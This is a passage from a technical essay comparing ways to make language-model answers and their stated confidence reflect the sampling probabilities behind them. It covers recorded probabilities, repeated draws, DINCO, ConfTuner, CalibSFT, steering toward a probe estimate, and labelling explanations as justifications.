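The most direct remedy is to save the probabilities when the sampler draws the answer. If the user later asks for a reason, the software adds a line to the context stating that "Yes" had a probability of 0.52, "No" had 0.48, and the sampler drew "No". The network can read that line from its first layer up, like any other text. This takes little extra work because the software has already computed the probabilities. The software can also record the temperature and cut-off, which the network never receives.

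Deciding which probabilities to save is harder. A one-word answer has one obvious position. In a longer answer, the decisive token can come in the middle of the reasoning, as "Mia" did for GPT-3.5, so saving probabilities only for the final answer would miss it. The software could save every position with a strong runner-up, but the probabilities don't show which runners-up would have changed the answer.

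The model also has to use the record. Developers could instruct it to begin its explanation with the split. They could also have the interface print the figures beside the reply, so the user sees them whatever the model writes. Sarkar similarly counts text from a separate, deterministic program as a true explanation because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

Models can at least summarise a record of this general kind. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) gave models lists of their own sampled answers and asked them to summarise the possibilities. The summaries were fairly faithful, as described below. But this test used samples rather than probabilities and asked for a summary rather than reasons, so a model asked to explain its answer might still read "0.48" and then argue only for "No".

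### Drawing the answer again

Users who can't see token probabilities can repeat the question in fresh conversations and count how often each answer appears. They can count different wordings of the same answer together. If the model reasons before answering, the counts also reflect the random sampling of every token in that reasoning.

The estimate is rough when the number of draws $n$ is small. If an answer has probability $p$, the standard error of its observed share is

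$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the tomato question, the standard error is 0.16 with ten draws and 0.05 with a hundred. Ten draws are enough to show that the question was close, since a near tie produces a split of nine to one or worse only about 2 percent of the time. Showing that "Yes" was slightly ahead would take roughly 2,400 draws. The Austen question needs far fewer. Ten new draws would all recommend *Pride and Prejudice* about 74 percent of the time, and the user would see that *Emma* was unusual.

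Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether a model could skip the sampling and describe its own distribution directly. They scored each description with a second model, which filled in missing words in fresh answers, once after reading the description and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The closer the two sets of guesses, the better the description. Scores for one of the larger models, Qwen2.5 72B, were typical (lower is better):

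| What the model wrote | Score |
|---|---|
| Its single most probable answer | 91 |
| A summary of all possible answers, on request | 94 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 96 |
| A summary of 20 of its own sampled answers | 84 |

Asking a model to summarize its possible answers without showing it samples produced a slightly worse description than just giving its top answer. Four reasoning models also did no better with this method. On 36 percent of all questions, Qwen offered several answers after reasoning step by step, even though its samples agreed on one. It listed answers that someone might give, whether or not it was likely to give them itself. When Qwen was given samples to read, its summaries scored about as well as summaries people wrote from samples.

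The scoring method detects missing answers better than wrong proportions. In 95 percent of comparisons, it scored a summary that named the alternatives higher than one that gave only the majority answer, but it scored percentages higher than a bare list of the same alternatives in only 83 percent. These results don't show that a model would report a 52 to 48 split accurately, so it is safest for the software to count the answers.

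Researchers can also restart an answer partway through to see where its outcome depended on chance. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) does this with two small Qwen models on mathematics problems, comparing restarts from 32-token stretches of high and low entropy at similar points in the text. Correct answers were much less likely to come out correct again when restarted from a high-entropy stretch than from a low-entropy one. A correct solution may therefore depend partly on sampled tokens that the model would often not produce again.

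Repeated sampling has to use the original settings, because greedy decoding would give the same answer every time and hide the near tie. Even if many draws agree, they show only what the model tends to answer, which may be wrong.

### Setting an answer against its rivals

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, trace part of the overconfidence to what they call suggestibility. When a model has little information about a subject, it assigns higher confidence to a claim because the claim appears in its prompt. If asked about each claim separately, it might give 60 percent to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and 60 percent to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true, so the total of 120 percent shows that the model is overconfident.

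Their method, DINCO, has the model generate rival answers and rate each one in a separate prompt. It then divides the confidence in the original answer, $c_0$, by the total:

$$c_{\text{norm}} = \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_k w_k c_k\right)}$$

Here $c_k$ is the confidence in rival $k$. A small language model sets the weight $w_k$, which is low if the rival repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer. The separate prompts matter because a model that sees all the candidates together can make its numbers add up to 100 percent by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency.

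The final score is the average of this figure and the answer's share among repeated samples. With Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, DINCO reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.097, from 0.240 for the model's unadjusted ratings and 0.236 for sampling alone. DINCO used five rivals and five samples, and sampling alone was still less well calibrated with 100 samples. Most of these tests measured confidence by the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No" when the model judged the answer. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only confidence ratings written as numbers, with GPT-4.1 on harder questions, the ECE was still lower than for sampling (0.161 against 0.220), but the scores separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.605 against 0.750).

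Suppose a model rates two answers separately and gives "No" 90 percent and "Yes" 80 percent. Dividing by the total lowers the rating for "No" to 53 percent, and averaging that with the 48 percent of sampled answers that were "No" gives about 50 percent. This usefully warns the user that the answer is uncertain, but the average mixes two quantities that can differ. When Qwen was given ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, the answer it was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest on only 592 questions.

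If the model recommends *Emma* in 3 percent of samples and is 80 percent sure that a new reader would enjoy it, the method can produce a misleading number. Praise for *Pride and Prejudice* doesn't contradict the model's claim about *Emma*, so the 80 percent stays unchanged. Averaging it with the 3 percent gives about 42 percent, which is neither the chance that the reader would enjoy the book nor the chance that the model would recommend it again. Wang and Stengel-Eskin designed the method for factual claims, where the two figures conflict less often.

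### Training the stated confidence

Another approach is to change the network so that the number it writes is better in the first place. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then state its confidence as a whole percentage. The training program reads the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each possible number $i$ from 0 to $N$, where $N$ is 100, and calculates

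$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

with $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody has to supply the correct confidence. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability $\eta$, the expected loss from stating $i/N$ is

$$\left(\frac{i}{N} - \eta\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the number the model states, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on stating the number closest to $\eta$. For near ties that turn out right 48 percent of the time, stating "48%" has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.47 for stating "95%".

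Li and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 2,000 answers each. The Llama model's average ECE across five sets of questions fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and its AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Its accuracy dropped slightly on all five sets. The training also carried over to ordinary language, such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken".

They also trained Llama to rate answers by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Llama saw only the text of the answers, so well-calibrated confidence in an answer doesn't require access to the distribution that produced it.

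Reinforcement learning can use a similar penalty, by rewarding right answers and subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method is limited because it learns only from numbers the model writes. The three reasoning models examined in the paper stated a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than one response in twenty. The training signal for a number is proportional to how often the model writes it, so a model that almost never writes "50%" gets almost no chance to learn when it should.

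Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of training on examples beforehand. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets the target

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\, q_x + \tfrac{1}{2}\, z$$

where $q_x$ is the share of the 50 responses that were right and $z$ is 1 or 0 for this response. Suppose an answer key counts "No" as the right answer about tomatoes. A "No" then has a target of 0.74 and a "Yes" has 0.24. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the targets average 0.48, the model's true success rate. On a new question where the model can't tell which of two nearly tied answers is right, these targets would teach it to say about 50 percent.

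Wang and colleagues also balanced the examples so that every target appeared equally often, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses. They then applied five kinds of reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B, with and without this preparation (CalibSFT), and tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks. CalibSFT improved average calibration and AUROC for all five. With the simplest reward, it lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on general questions, so the two stages work better together.

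A failed experiment shows why the low targets matter. In a preregistered study, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B how reliable its own answers were. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set its target, between 5 and 95 percent. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but it measures accuracy against an answer key, so ten identical wrong answers get the lowest target.

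The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false content. This removed nearly all the low targets, so the model learned to write a high number every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by almost 8 points. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped at that point.

Cacioli then put the excluded questions back. The AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from the entropy of the first token. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But this second attempt was not part of the plan, used a single training run and again lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

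It also helps little with near ties. The model had answered 85 percent of the training questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and it learned to state almost only 5 or 95 percent. A user who asked about a near tie would therefore see one extreme or the other. Answers marked 95 percent were right 77 percent of the time.

### Steering the rating towards an internal estimate

Training isn't necessary if the model already holds a good estimate that its ratings don't reflect. Miao and Ungar use a probe to read the model's expected success rate from its state at the end of the question. They then add a pattern to the model's states while it writes its rating. To choose the pattern's strength, they measure the average rating at each strength, from strongly negative to strongly positive, on a separate set of questions. They then look up the strength that should produce a rating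 equal to the probe's estimate.

On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.351 to 0.033 for a Mistral model, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures are based on the average of 50 ratings per question, compared with accuracy over 50 solutions, so a single rating in one conversation would be noisier.

Since the internal estimate is for the question, not the sampled answer, the user would read about 48 percent after either "Yes" or "No", which does little harm. It does more harm when the sampled answer is unlikely. If a model answers a factual question correctly 97 times in 100, the three users who get a wrong answer will also read "97 percent".

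### Labelling the reasons as a justification

Sarkar proposes changing how users interpret a model's reasons, without changing the probabilities or the confidence. Sarkar calls a model's account of its own output an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it describes. When a user asks for an explanation, the chatbot would say that it can't explain its own behaviour, give arguments for and against its answer, and add, "This is not an explanation of my previous response."

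Sarkar did not test this wording on users, but cites studies in which small prompts changed how people think. In one, asking readers questions such as what they had understood so far improved their comprehension. Those results make it plausible that a label would help, though one that appears on every explanation may become as easy to ignore as the standard warning that AI can make mistakes. The wording's claim of complete inability is also too strong for models that can sometimes use traces of their earlier predictions. A safer label would be "These are reasons for the answer, not a record of how I chose it."

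The label is the same whether "No" had a probability of 0.48 or 0.99. The request for arguments on both sides may be more valuable, since a user who has read the culinary case for "Yes" is less likely to be surprised when the model gives that answer in another conversation.

### The same near tie under each remedy

The table shows what a user might read after the sampler draws "No", again assuming an answer key lists "No" as correct. The numbers are illustrative.

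| Remedy | What the user might read | How likely was "No"? | Is "No" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded probabilities | "It was nearly even, 52 to 48 for 'Yes', and the draw fell on 'No'." | Yes, exactly | No estimate |
| Ten new draws | "In ten more tries, the answer was 'Yes' six times and 'No' four times." | Yes, roughly | Only if agreement tracks accuracy |
| Rating rival answers | "No. Confidence: 50%." | Partly, through the samples | Estimate |
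| Trained confidence | "No, because a tomato develops from the ovary of a flower. Confidence: 48%." | No | Estimate |
| Steered confidence | "Confidence: 48%", after either answer | No | Estimate for the question |
| Label | "Here are arguments for and against my answer, not an account of how I chose it." | No | No estimate |

The trained model's reply is the most misleading of these replies, because its number estimates the chance that the answer is correct but happens to match the token probability. The reason given with the number is as one-sided as before. The loss in *ConfTuner* scores only the stated number, and CalibSFT teaches the model to imitate reasoning that led to right answers. Neither method rewards the model for giving reasons on the other side. A user could easily read "48%" as doubt about the botany, which is sound, when the doubt was about which definition to use.

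Developers could combine the remedies by having the software supply the recorded split, while the model argues both sides and states its confidence separately. A reply might read: "'Yes' and 'No' were nearly even, and 'No' was drawn. Botanists class a tomato as a fruit, while cooks treat it as a vegetable. I'm confident of both facts, but the answer depends on which sense you meant." The user would know to expect "Yes" in about half of new conversations. The reply still wouldn't explain why the network weighed the two definitions so evenly, because a recorded probability doesn't include its causes.
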